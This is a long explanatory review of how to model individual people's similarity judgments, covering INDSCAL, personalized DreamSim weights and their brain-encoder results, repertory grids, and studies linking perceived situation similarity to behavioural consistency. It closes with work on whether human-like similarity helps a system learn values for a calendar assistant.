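d_jk = √[Σ w_t (x_jt − x_kt)²]

Here x_jt is the position of item j on dimension t, which is the same for everyone, and w_t is the weight this person gives the dimension. Someone with a weight of zero ignores the dimension.

The three situations from the first section show how weights can reverse a choice. Their coordinates for work and sociability are (3, 4) for the dinner with the boss, (0, 5) for the drinks with friends and (5, 0) for the team meeting. Let a be a person's weight for work and b their weight for sociability.

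| Pair | Squared distance | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 4, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner and drinks | 9a + b | 10 | 37 |
| Dinner and meeting | 4a + 16b | 20 | 32 |
| Drinks and meeting | 25a + 25b | 50 | 125 |

With equal weights, the dinner and the drinks are closest, so the meeting is the odd one out. With a weight of 4 for work, the dinner and the meeting are closest, so the drinks are the odd one out. The choice changes when work is weighted more than three times as heavily as sociability.

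This distance formula came from C. B. Horan, who submitted it to a journal in 1964, though the paper wasn't published until 1969. Horan had no way to estimate each person's weights. Carroll and Chang found one, which Heiser called "a stroke of genius" in a commentary for the Psychometric Society. They converted the distances into products of three numbers: a weight and the positions of two items. If you hold two of the three sets of numbers fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the third. Their program solves for each set in turn, repeating until the numbers stop changing.

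The weights also determine the direction of the axes. Rotating an ordinary map doesn't change its distances, so its axes have no special meaning. But rotating an INDSCAL map changes the distances for anyone whose weights are unequal, so the differences between people help show which dimensions they use.

### DreamSim, a model of what everyone agrees on

An INDSCAL map contains only items that people have judged, but Chong and colleagues needed predictions for thousands of photographs that nobody had judged. Their eight participants came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a brain-imaging project in which each person looked at up to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. Each participant had also spent 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs by similarity, which gave 4,950 dissimilarities per person. Rating those pairs one at a time would have taken nearly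 four hours at the speed of the Leuven students who rated pictures of birds. The 9,000 photographs in one person's training set form about 40 million pairs.

To fill the gap, Chong and colleagues used DreamSim, a neural network that predicts how similar two images look to people. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) began with 100,000 triplets of computer-generated images, each made up of a reference image and two variations. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose the variation that looked more like the reference. Fu and colleagues dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed with the earlier votes, which left 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes. They then joined the embeddings of three existing image networks and adjusted under 1% of the networks' parameters to fit these votes.

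DreamSim matched 96.2% of the votes in Fu and colleagues' data. The figure is so high partly because they had removed the triplets that people disagreed on. This was sensible for them because they wanted automatic judgments that all observers share, but those triplets would matter most for modeling individuals. The three images in a triplet also came from the same prompt, such as a request for an image of a particular animal. The votes therefore concerned things like pose, color and layout, rather than whether a kitchen is more like a street or a beach.

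### Learning 1,792 weights for each person

DreamSim represents each image by 1,792 numbers. Chong and colleagues left the network unchanged and learned one weight for each number, separately for each participant. The predicted similarity of images i and j is:

S(i, j) = cos(w ⊙ e_i, w ⊙ e_j)

The two embeddings are e_i and e_j, w is the person's list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Since w multiplies both embeddings, a weight of 2 quadruples the corresponding number's contribution to their inner product. INDSCAL applies its weights directly to squared differences, so the weights are not squared.

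To find the weights, a program makes this loss as small as possible:

mean of [z(S) − z(P)]² + λ × mean of (w_t − 1)²

P is the person's similarity for a pair of images, and z rescales a set of similarities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, the first part equals 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the model's similarities and the person's, so reducing it is the same as raising the correlation.

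The second part penalizes weights that move away from 1. If every weight is 1, the penalty is zero and the model is the original DreamSim. Chong and colleagues set λ to 1. If half the weights rose to 1.3 and the other half fell to 0.7, the penalty would be 0.09, so the change would be worthwhile only if it raised r by more than 0.045.

Without a penalty, 1,792 weights could easily fit chance features of the training images. Chong and colleagues fitted the weights to 80 images at a time. These make 3,160 pairs, which are far from independent because each image appears in 79 of them. The researchers tested the model on the 190 pairs among the other 20 images. They changed which 20 images were used for testing until every image had been included, and repeated the procedure with ten random divisions.

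### The results, including the brain models

On the test pairs, the correlation with the person's judgments rose for all eight people, from an average of 0.245 for the original DreamSim to 0.314 for the personalized versions.

Chong and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced the differences between people. For each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight people, they calculated the correlation between the two people's judgments and the correlation between their two models' judgments. Across the pairs, these two measures correlated at 0.766, so people who judged the photographs alike usually had models that did too.

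The study mainly aimed to improve brain encoders, which are models that predict how each small part of one person's visual cortex will respond to a photograph. Chong and colleagues further trained each participant's existing encoder so that photographs with similar DreamSim embeddings would have similar predicted brain responses. They trained one version using the original DreamSim and another using the DreamSim fitted to that participant.

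| Model | Correlation with the person's judgments | Match with the differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Original DreamSim | 0.245 | None, since it is the same for everyone |
| Personalized DreamSim | 0.314 | 0.766 |
| Brain encoder | 0.192 | −0.026 |
| Encoder trained on original DreamSim | 0.287 | −0.099 |
| Encoder trained on personalized DreamSim | 0.377 | 0.508 |

Training on average similarity raised the encoders' fit to individuals by about half, and the test statistic implies that it helped seven of the eight people. Yet the resulting encoders still did not capture which people judged the photographs similarly. Only the personalized training added that. The fourth model's gain in the first column of numbers therefore came from moving closer to what people have in common, not from becoming more personal. Both kinds of training made the encoders worse at predicting brain responses,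 by 7% and 9% on average.

### Did the weights adapt to the person or to the task?

DreamSim was trained on comparisons between variations on one subject, but the participants arranged 100 very different scenes. New weights could raise the score just by making DreamSim better at comparing scenes, which would help it predict anyone's judgments. Avitan and Golan's results show that such a gain is possible, because giving each number in a network's embeddings one weight, the same for everyone, raised average accuracy by about six percentage points.

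Chong and colleagues have the data to tell how much of the gain came from adapting to the task and how much from adapting to the person. They scored each of the eight personalized models against all eight people's judgments and marked the model that did best for each person. But they don't report how well the models matched other people on average, or whether the advantage of a person's own model was statistically significant. If a model fitted to one participant correlated with the others' judgments at 0.314, the whole gain would come from adapting to the task; at 0.29, about two-thirds of it would; and at 0.245, the whole gain would be personal.

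Counting how often a person's own model comes first is a weaker test. With eight models, that would happen by chance for about one person in eight, and even if all eight people's own models came first, the margins might be tiny.

Much of the gain may not be specific to each person. *Revealing Feature Spaces Underlying Similarity Judgments of Natural Scenes in Individual Participants* (2022) describes what appear to be the same eight arrangements, and reports that two people's judgments correlated at only 0.24 on average. The original DreamSim therefore predicted a participant about as well as another participant did. The formulas from the section on word ratings give the other values in this table. They assume that every pair of people is equally similar.

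| Predictor of one person's judgments | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One other participant | 0.24 |
| Original DreamSim | 0.245 |
| Personalized DreamSim | 0.314 |
| Average of the seven other participants | about 0.41 |
| A perfect model of what the participants share | about 0.49 |

If the estimates are right, averaging the other seven people's arrangements would predict the eighth person's better than the personalized model does. The personalized models still fail to capture much of what the participants have in common. The original DreamSim's correlation with that shared structure would be 0.245/0.49, or 0.50. Raising that correlation to 0.64 would produce the entire gain, even if the models learned nothing about individuals.

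A good control would be to learn one set of weights from seven people's judgments and test it on the eighth person's judgments of new images. Personal weights would be worth having only if they predicted those judgments better than the pooled weights did. Chong and colleagues report no such control.

The 0.766 figure is better evidence that the weights contain something personal, because weights that adapted only to the task would be roughly the same for everyone. But it could also arise if all eight people had the same view of the scenes and some placed them more carefully. The careful people's arrangements would agree most with one another, and so would their models, because the program would have learned them from cleaner data. Chong and colleagues also expected a high figure, since two people with similar arrangements give the program similar training data.

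### Eight people and no retest

A gain for all eight people gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest this test can produce with that many people. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the test can't be used to tell why the scores rose. Eight people are also too few to show how much the benefit varies from person to person, and volunteers who spend 30 or more sessions in a scanner may not be typical.

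A correlation of 0.314 corresponds to about 10% of the variance. How poor that is depends on how consistent the participants were, and Chong and colleagues report neither a retest nor a personal noise ceiling. Suppose a participant arranged the photographs again a month later and the two arrangements correlated at 0.24, the same as two different people's. A model would then have no apparent stable personal view to learn, and its best possible correlation with one arrangement would be √0.24, or 0.49. If the two arrangements correlated at 0.60, the best possible correlation would be 0.77, and only a personalized model could reach most of the range between 0.49 and 0.77.

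A larger study came close to measuring this. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025), 63 people arranged the same 100 photographs, and also one-sentence captions for them, in 45-minute sessions at least a week apart. The average arrangement of the photographs correlated at 0.781 with the average arrangement of the captions. The correlation between one person's arrangement of the photographs and one person's arrangement of the captions averaged only 0.161.

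Each participant also arranged the photographs a second time, with every picture hidden behind a white rectangle until the cursor reached it. Simkova and colleagues used this second version as a control for the difficulty of the caption task. They don't report the correlation between each person's two photograph arrangements, which would give an estimate of that person's consistency, though probably a low one because the second version was harder.

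Chong and colleagues name DreamSim as a limitation, and better models of average similarity now exist. On an odd-one-out test in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), DreamSim scored 50.5%, GPT-5.4 57.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.0%, while a model that the paper's researchers trained for the task scored 65.0%. If repeating the personalization with a stronger base model produced a smaller gain, the weights had probably been making up for DreamSim's weaknesses. If the gain stayed at 0.07 or grew, it would more likely reflect the individuals.

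### How many answers other methods need

Personalization could also skip DreamSim and learn a separate embedding from one person's answers alone. *Revealing Feature Spaces* did this with odd-one-out choices derived from each participant's arrangement, representing each of the 100 scenes with 90 numbers. The similarities calculated from a person's embedding correlated at 0.887 with that person's own matrix. This result isn't directly comparable with 0.314, because the embedding uses 9,000 numbers to describe 4,950 dissimilarities between scenes the person had already arranged, and it has no numbers for a new photograph.

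*Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (Mundnich, Booth and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that the number of triplet answers needed for a fairly accurate embedding grows in proportion to m × n × log n, for n items in m dimensions. For 100 scenes in five dimensions, the expression comes to about 2,300, far fewer than the 485,100 possible questions of the form "Is a more like b or c?" But the proof gives only the rate of growth, so the real number could be several times higher or lower.

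Another approach is to spread the cost over many users. In the model of Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, each item has d features, and all users share one metric, a rule for calculating distance that can weight features and combinations of features. Each user also has an ideal point, an imaginary item that they would like best. A user prefers item i to item j if i is closer to their ideal point. The shared metric has d(d + 1)/2 numbers to learn and each ideal point has d, so K users must each answer at least this many questions on average:

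d + d(d + 1)/(2K)

With 66 features, the number of dimensions in the THINGS data, a single user would have to give at least 2,277 answers. The minimum falls to about 88 each with 100 users and about 68 each with 1,000. These figures assume that every answer is the exact difference between two distances. People only say which item they prefer, and are sometimes inconsistent, so they would have to give more answers, but the number still grows with the number of features, d, in much the same way. If only r combinations of the features matter, the number of answers per user grows with r instead of d.

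Canal and colleagues need so many fewer answers because they assume that everyone judges similarity in the same way and differs only in preferences. In their model, two people could disagree about whether they enjoy formal dinners, but not about whether a formal dinner resembles a board meeting. The model therefore leaves out individual differences in judging similarity, which INDSCAL was designed to capture.

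Their own data suggest that the assumption can be too strict. In that dataset, 48 people gave their preferences between every pair of 37 colors. With fewer than about 20 pairs per person, a shared metric predicted new choices slightly better. With many more pairs, a separate metric for each person did better. The colors have only three features, so a personal metric and ideal point take just nine numbers. With 66 features, a separate metric would probably need many more pairs before it did better. It makes sense to begin with what people share and allow more personal differences as the answers accumulate. Chong and colleagues' loss doesn't do this, because its first part is an average and the penalty stays equally strong however many pairs a person judges.

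A program can also choose which questions to ask, as in *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (Heim, Berger and colleagues, 2015). The method learns weights for features that the items already have, then adds free dimensions for whatever those features miss. For each item, it estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty and selects the one with the largest estimated reduction.

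Heim and colleagues tested this with 85 photographs of shoes, after collecting answers to all 296,310 possible questions from about 1,020 people. An image network's own features predicted the wrong answer 38.8% of the time. Most of the methods they compared did better after 170 answers, collected in two rounds of 85. Actively selecting the questions, rather than picking them at random, helped only a little with the shoes but much more with a set of foods. In a simulation with artificial items, it made results worse for the first few rounds, when there was too little information to judge which questions were useful. Mundnich and colleagues chose their questions at random because, they note, active selection is not guaranteed to do better in this problem.

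| Method | What it learns about one person | Answers it needs | Does it cover new items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate embedding | A position for every item | Grows with m × n × log n | No |
| Personal weights on DreamSim | 1,792 weights | 45 minutes of arranging in the one test | Yes |
| Shared metric | An ideal point | At least d + d(d + 1)/(2K) | Yes |
| Chosen questions with features | Weights and free dimensions | 170 to beat the unweighted shoe features | Only through the features |

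The 170 answers came from many people, so they aren't evidence that 170 would be enough for one person. Chong and colleagues also don't report results for fewer than 80 training images. Ten minutes of arranging might have worked nearly as well as 45, or three hours might have worked much better.

### What new weights cannot add

In the table of the three situations, the squared distance between the drinks and the meeting is 25a + 25b, which is greater than the other two squared distances for any positive weights. No reweighting can therefore make the dinner the odd one out. But a person might well choose the dinner. Suppose the drinks and the meeting are both video calls, and this person cares about whether they have to leave the house. The map needs a third dimension to represent that. If the two calls have a value of 1 on it and the dinner has 0, the dinner becomes the odd one out when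 the new dimension's weight is above 40 and the other two weights are 1.

DreamSim's 1,792 numbers capture many more distinctions than this map, but all of them come from what an image looks like. A participant whose dog resembles one in a photograph might place that photograph near pictures of home. No number in the embedding represents "looks like my dog", so the program can only approximate this by changing weights that affect many other photographs too. Replacing the weights with a full table, as Avitan and Golan did, would let the model combine the numbers in new ways, but each new number would still be a weighted sum of the old ones. The table would also require 3.2 million weights per person.

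The free dimensions that Heim and colleagues use can represent a missing distinction, but only for items that the person has already judged. A program could learn from several answers that the drinks and the meeting belong together, but it could not place next week's book club without a feature, such as a note in the calendar entry that the club meets by video. Even with the right features, the model gives each person one fixed set of weights, but someone may care about leaving the house on a weeknight and not at all on a Saturday.

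## Perceived similarity of situations and a person's own behaviour

Researchers can ask a user which features of next week's book club matter to them. In 1955, the psychologist George Kelly published a method for this, the repertory grid. He developed it as part of his theory that people interpret the world through their own distinctions, which he called personal constructs.

### The repertory grid

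Kelly mainly used the grid to study how someone sees other people. The participant names a real person for each role on a list, such as mother or closest friend. The interviewer picks three of these people and asks what two of them have in common that the third lacks. The participant names that feature and its opposite, then says which of the other people have the feature. The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three. The answers form a grid with a column for each person and a row for each feature and its opposite.

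The method also works with situations. Given dinner with the boss, drinks with friends and a team meeting, a person might group the dinner and the meeting as occasions when they have to watch what they say. The odd-one-out task would record only that this person chose the drinks. The grid also records the reason, which an assistant could use to ask about the book club. However, people may not be able to name every distinction they use.

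Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, used a grid of situations to study a long-running dispute about whether people behave consistently across a wide range of situations. In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel had argued that there was no good evidence that they do, except perhaps in intelligence. Krahé thought researchers should instead look for consistency across situations that the person sees as similar. Someone who is talkative at parties and silent in seminars may still be consistent in this sense.

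### Three studies of anxious moments

Krahé tested this idea in three studies with students at the University of Sussex. The students described situations from their own lives that had made them anxious. Krahé chose such situations because they matter to people and allow many different reactions.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 23 | 28 | 25 |
| Situations per student | 8 | 12 | 12 |
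| Pairs of situations | 28 | 66 | 66 |
| Sessions | 3, a week apart | 5 over six months | 6 over six months |

In the first study, the students listed situations in which other people were judging them, they were in physical danger, they didn't know what to expect, or they felt uncomfortable with others. Seventeen of the original 25 students named an interview, but only 22.7% of the situations were named by at least five students. Five students mentioned an attack by a member of their family, which a researcher writing a standard list might easily have left out.

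The other two studies used the grid. Each student named three situations of each kind and then produced ten distinctions by comparing them in sets of three. One woman's situations included riding a runaway horse, starting her first job and going to her mother's funeral. She distinguished events that needed mental preparation from events that just happened, and experiences controlled by a man from those in which she had autonomy.

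Krahé measured how similar the situations seemed to each student in four ways:

- **Global similarity:** The student rated how alike each pair of situations was, from 0 to 4.
- **Prototype:** The student listed the characteristic features of each situation. Two situations were similar if their lists had many features in common.
- **Social episode:** The student rated each situation on seven scales, such as from "in control" to "not in control". Two situations were similar if their ratings were close. In the second and third studies, the scales came from the student's own grid.
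- **Script:** The student listed the main events of each situation, as if for a film. Two situations were similar if their lists had many events in common.

Features and events counted as shared only if the student had worded them identically, so the prototype and script measures probably missed many similarities.

The students also described their behavior. In the first two studies, they rated 20 reactions to each situation, such as a faster heartbeat or feeling helpless. In the third, they listed eight things they had done or physically felt. In the second and third studies, they also rated how similar their behavior had been overall in each pair of situations.

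For each student, Krahé then correlated perceived similarity with similarity of behavior across all pairs of situations. This is much like RSA, except that both matrices come from the same person. The table gives the averages over students.

| How Krahé measured perceived similarity | Study 1: 20 reactions | Study 2: 20 reactions | Study 2: overall rating | Study 3: listed behaviors | Study 3: overall rating |
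|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global similarity | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Prototype | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Social episode | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Script | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The average correlations were all positive, but students differed widely. Correlations between global similarity and the 20 reactions ranged from −0.01 to 0.67 in the first study and from 0.00 to 0.79 in the second. Correlations between global similarity and the overall rating of behavior ranged from 0.32 to 0.95 in the second study and from −0.07 to 0.87 in the third.

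The prototype, social episode and script measures correlated with one another at only 0.20 to 0.38 on average in the last two studies. They seem to capture different aspects of how people see situations, and none was consistently the best predictor of behavior.

Krahé compared the first study with one from 1978 by David Magnusson and Bo Ekehammar, who gave everyone the same situations. Their average correlation between perceived similarity and reactions was 0.15, compared with 0.37 in Krahé's study (0.40 with the averaging method used in the table). This suggests that the correlation is stronger when the situations come from people's own lives, but the two studies also had different participants, so a better test would give the same people both kinds of situation.

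### What the high correlations mean

The highest averages, 0.72 and 0.66, come from two ratings that the same person made on the same kind of scale. A person who thought two situations were alike may have assumed that they had behaved alike in both, without recalling and comparing what they did.

The other measures of behavior give some support to this explanation. In the third study, students' overall ratings of their behavior correlated at 0.66 with how similar the situations seemed to them, but at only 0.37 with the behaviors they had listed themselves. In the second study, the figures were 0.72 for perceived similarity and 0.46 for the 20 reactions. If the overall ratings came mainly from memories of behavior, we might expect them to match the more detailed reports better. But those reports had weaknesses, since the 20 reactions were mostly short-term signs of anxiety and listed behaviors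 counted as shared only if the wording was identical. The true relationship probably lies between the lower and higher figures.

Memory for earlier ratings is a less likely explanation, because in the second study about three months passed between the ratings of the situations and the ratings of behavior.

People can also judge which behaviors go together without remembering any particular occasion. Semin and Krahé (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, asked 60 students how similar 21 pairs of statements about behavior were in meaning. One pair was about keeping a neat desk and taking thorough class notes. The students' average ratings correlated with how closely researchers had found the behaviors to be related in earlier studies, at 0.86 for conscientious behavior, 0.68 for friendly behavior and 0.61 for extraverted behavior. Krahé's participants could likewise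 have used the meaning of "job interview" and "giving a short talk" to judge how similarly they had behaved. If so, their answers would not be independent evidence of what happened, even if they were right.

A different problem with the prototype and script measures is that people often included their own behavior in their descriptions of situations. One man's script for a seminar included trying to avoid the tutor's gaze, and a woman's script for a road accident included her heart beating fast, which was also one of the 20 reactions. Some of the correlation between scripts and behavior therefore comes from people describing the same behavior twice.

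Krahé tried to get reports from other people. In a pilot test, Krahé asked 20 students to name moments when they had been anxious and at least two witnesses to each. Many moments had no witnesses, and many students didn't want the witnesses to learn that they had been anxious, so Krahé kept to self-reports. In the third study, students rated how likely they would be to repeat each behavior they had listed, and their ratings correlated at 0.77 with those they gave four months later. This shows that their expectations were fairly stable, but not that they had described their behavior accurately.

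The small samples are less of a problem for the averages than for explaining individual differences. All 28 students in the second study and 24 of the 25 in the third had a positive correlation between the two overall ratings. But the studies can't explain why one student's correlation was 0.95 and another's was 0.32. Krahé checked whether students who considered themselves consistent had higher correlations, and found little or no relationship for six of the eight combinations of measures. The significance tests for individuals are also too lenient, because they treat the 66 overlapping pairs as independent.

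The students chose situations from four broad kinds, and a stranger could guess that two physical dangers would feel alike and lead to similar reactions. So even a completely accurate correlation of 0.72 would not show that a student grouped situations in an unusual way. To find out whether a person's own view adds anything, researchers need to compare it with someone else's view of the same situations.

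### The person's own view and a stranger's

Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010), in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, made this comparison with 202 students in California. On four days over several weeks, each student wrote a short description of what they had been doing at a set time the day before, such as "I was watching TV". They then sorted 81 statements about the situation, such as "Context is potentially anxiety-inducing", into nine groups, from least to most characteristic, and did the same with 67 statements about their behavior. Sherman (2011), in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior*, reprints the study in full.

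Four research assistants also read each short description and sorted the 81 statements about the situation. This gave two measures of how similar a student's situations were, one from the student and one from strangers.

Students who described their four situations as more alike also reported more consistent behavior. Similarity correlated with consistency at 0.66 when measured from the students' own descriptions and at 0.33 when measured from the strangers'. The two measures of similarity correlated with each other at 0.42. When Sherman and colleagues used both to predict consistency, the students' own descriptions had a standardized weight of 0.64 and the strangers' only 0.06, so the strangers' descriptions added almost nothing.

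These figures compare students with one another, so they show that people whose situations are more similar behave more consistently. An AI assistant needs to identify which of one user's situations go together. To examine this within each student, the researchers correlated similarity with consistency across the six possible pairs of that student's four situations. With the students' own descriptions, the correlation averaged 0.63 and was positive for more than 87% of students. A correlation across six pairs is very imprecise for any one person, and one student's was −0.88. The researchers did not repeat this analysis with the strangers' descriptions, because the same stranger had sometimes rated several of a student's situations and that stranger's rating habits would have affected the result.

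The strangers were at a disadvantage because they had only the short descriptions. Someone who reads "I was at work" doesn't know whether the shift was quiet or the manager was angry. A friend who knew these facts might have predicted the student's behavior much better, even if the friend grouped situations differently.

The students also described each situation and their behavior in the same session. If a student rushed through both tasks on the third day, both of that day's descriptions would match those of the other days poorly. All three pairs involving the third day would then have low similarity and low consistency, which would raise the student's correlation even if behavior had nothing to do with the situation. A bad mood on one day could have a similar effect. The strangers' descriptions don't share these errors, so their lower correlation is in one way more trustworthy.

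In another analysis of the same data, Sherman examined how each student's description of a situation departed from what the strangers' descriptions predicted. The departures were related to personality, which suggests they were not all mistakes. Extraverts were more likely than introverts to see themselves as the center of attention, for example, and people with high well-being saw their situations as more positive. The personality scores were also self-reports, but the students had given them in an earlier session, so a bad mood on one day can't easily explain the pattern.

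### When researchers observe the behavior

In two laboratory experiments by Michael Furr and David Funder (2004), which Sherman describes, researchers observed participants' behavior directly instead of relying on self-reports. In the first, participants twice sat on a couch for five minutes with a stranger of the opposite sex. The setting was the same both times, but participants differed in how similar they found the two occasions. Those who saw them as more different behaved less consistently.

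This is the best evidence here that a person's own view of situations is related to what they do. But it doesn't show which causes which. A participant who happened to talk more on the second occasion might have found it different for that reason. The stranger's behavior could also have affected both how the participant behaved and how the participant saw the occasion.

In the second experiment, Furr and Funder measured similarity by whether the participant had the same partner and the same kind of task. Behavior was more consistent when these were the same, so facts about a situation that anyone can check also help predict consistency. In an earlier study by Charles Lord (1982), however, similarity ratings that reflected a consensus among people did not predict how consistent people's conscientiousness was from one situation to another.

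In a more recent conference abstract, *Predicting Personality Coherence across Personality Trait Categories*, McKenna, Caldwell and Cervone (2019) used each participant's beliefs about themselves and their circumstances to find groups of situations that belonged together for that person. Within these groups, participants reported consistently high or consistently low frequencies of the relevant behavior. The behavior was again self-reported.

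Overall, people's own views of their situations predicted their behavior better than strangers' views did, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The study with the clearest comparison relied on self-reports, and the experiments with observed behavior covered only brief laboratory meetings.

### Describing a user's situations to a model

None of these studies compared an AI model's grouping of situations with one person's. A model could start with dimensions that apply to everyone, as in INDSCAL. *Psychological situations illuminate the meaning of human behavior* (Halevy, Kreps and De Dreu, 2019) reviews two sets of these dimensions. DIAMONDS, which grew out of the 81 statements that Sherman's students sorted, has eight: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. CAPTION, which other researchers derived from adjectives people use to describe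 situations, has seven, including how typical, important or funny a situation is.

A model could rate each event in a user's calendar on these dimensions and learn how much weight the user gives each one. But shared dimensions may miss personal distinctions. The woman in Krahé's study who separated experiences controlled by a man from those in which she had autonomy applied that distinction to eight of her 12 situations. The closest DIAMONDS dimension is probably adversity, which includes being bossed around but also threats and competition. Two situations could therefore have the same adversity score but be on opposite sides of her distinction. A short grid interview could identify the distinction so that it can be added to the model.

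Researchers could test such a model by putting it in the place of the strangers in the study by Sherman and colleagues. The model would read the same short descriptions, and the researchers would check how well its similarities predicted each person's behavior. They could then give it the person's grid and see whether its predictions improved. As a control, they could give it another person's grid. If that helped just as much, the improvement would come from extra information about situations in general.

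Data on the user's behavior should come from a source other than the user's ratings. For the assistant that holds calls, a phone log would show which calls the user answered at dinner with the boss, at drinks and in the team meeting.

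## Do human-like representations help a system learn what people value?

A phone log records what a user did in past situations, but an assistant also has to predict what the user would want in new ones. Suppose a user has accepted drinks with friends (+1) and declined a team meeting (−1), and now receives an invitation to dinner with the boss. A simple method is to average the two known answers, giving more weight to the situation that is more like the dinner:

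prediction = Σ(s × v) / Σs

Here v is the user's answer for a known situation and s is that situation's similarity to the dinner. If the assistant's similarities are 0.8 for the drinks and 0.3 for the meeting, the prediction is (0.8 − 0.3)/1.1, or +0.45, which means accepting. If the user's own similarities are 0.3 for the drinks and 0.8 for the meeting, the same calculation gives −0.45, so the assistant gets the dinner wrong even though it has both known preferences right.

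Something similar can happen with moral judgments. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people's judgments of whistleblowers with those of five language models. The models judged the whistleblowers' character much as people did on average, but attributed different motives to them. Suppose one person approves of a whistleblower for wanting to protect the public, and another approves of her for following company rules. They could easily disagree about someone who broke the rules to protect the public.

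### Learning average values from similar actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a program learns values faster, and with fewer harmful choices, if its similarity judgments are closer to people's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a break from remote work to stretch. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and compassion, with 20 people per scale. The researchers averaged both kinds of rating.

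The main experiment worked like this:

1. The learner received a table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of 20 language models. It could not change the table.
2. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25. It favored actions with high predicted scores but sometimes tried ones whose scores were still uncertain.
3. It received a score close to people's average rating of the action, and updated its predictions.
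4. It then chose among the other 25 actions without any more feedback.

The learner used kernel regression, which closely resembles the weighted average above but also accounts for how similar the known cases are to one another. Wynn and colleagues measured each model's alignment as the Spearman correlation between its similarities and people's average similarities. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest, so no model matched people very closely.

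For morality, learners whose similarities aligned better with people's did better on the new actions. Alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average score of the chosen actions and at −0.69 with the number of immoral choices (those scoring below 50). While the learners were still receiving feedback, the correlation with average score was weaker, at 0.36, and better-aligned learners had a slight tendency to make more immoral choices (a correlation of 0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners chose more actions scoring just under 50 and far fewer scoring near zero.

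The 20 models differ in many ways besides alignment, so these correlations don't show that alignment caused the improvement. Wynn and colleagues got better evidence by gradually moving each model's similarities toward people's average. The learner's results improved for every model.

They also varied alignment directly in a simulation with artificial moral scores. They calculated similarities from the scores, then replaced some of the scores with random ones and recalculated the similarities. In more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, the correlation between alignment and the number of immoral choices was between −0.70 and −0.80. Below a certain level of alignment, the learners did worse than one that ignored similarity. But the original similarities revealed much of the answer, since two actions counted as alike exactly when their moral scores were close, so the experiments with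 human ratings are a fairer test.

### Which similarities matter most

The dinner example shows why some errors in similarity do more harm than others. Let c be the similarity between the drinks and the meeting, and let every situation have a similarity of 1 to itself. Kernel regression without any allowance for noise then predicts this for the dinner:

(0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − c)

The prediction is 0.50 if c is 0 and 0.63 if c is 0.2. An error in c changes the strength of the prediction but not whether the assistant accepts. Swapping the known situations' similarities to the new one (0.8 and 0.3) reverses the decision.

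Wynn and colleagues reached the same conclusion mathematically for some simplified cases, and their data are consistent with it. For morality, the average score on new actions correlated at 0.77 with alignment on pairs of one familiar and one new action, and at 0.50 with alignment on pairs of two familiar actions. An assistant that can ask only a few questions should therefore ask how a new situation compares with situations it already has answers for.

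Human similarity judgments don't help with every task. As a control, Wynn and colleagues had the learner predict the length of each description in characters, and also tried similarities based only on length. The table shows how many of 1,000 choices scored below 50.

| What the learner had to predict | Similarities | While learning | Among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | People's average | 38 | 18 |
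| Morality | Length | 594 | 438 |
| Compassion | People's average | 57 | 410 |
| Compassion | Length | 650 | 562 |
| Length | People's average | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

Length-based similarities were better for learning about length, but not for choosing among new actions. Wynn and colleagues attribute this exception to a few unlucky divisions of the actions. The compassion result is more worrying because the learner made 410 poor choices among new actions even with people's own average similarities. People may have judged overall similarity by many things unrelated or only loosely related to compassion.

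### Whose values the learner learned

Wynn and colleagues describe their experiment as a simulation of personalization, but it used average similarities and average values, taken from different people. The results show that the average person's similarities help a program learn the average person's values, but not that a user's own similarities help it learn that user's values. That seems likely, given that the students' own views of their situations predicted their behavior better than strangers' views did, but it needs to be tested separately.

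Individual similarities might matter for one of the ten scales, people's ratings of how difficult the actions were. On this scale, better alignment did not improve choices among new actions, and its correlation with the average score was −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends on each person's abilities, and they suggest testing alignment with one individual. This is plausible, but people's average similarities were still useful, leading to 144 low-scoring choices among new actions, compared with 574 for similarities based on length.

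Chatbots may also need less help with average values than these simple learners did. When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models play a text version of the game, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run. Alignment correlated at only −0.16 with the number of immoral choices, since there were so few to prevent. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. Newer chatbots probably know even more about which actions most people consider wrong, but they can't infer from that whether a particular user would rather skip dinner with the boss.

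### When poorly aligned models learn well

A model whose representations are closer to people's does not always learn better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) measured how closely 491 image models matched more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. It then tested few-shot learning, in which the models learned new categories from between one and 80 photographs of each. The most closely aligned models did best, but the least aligned did better than those in the middle.

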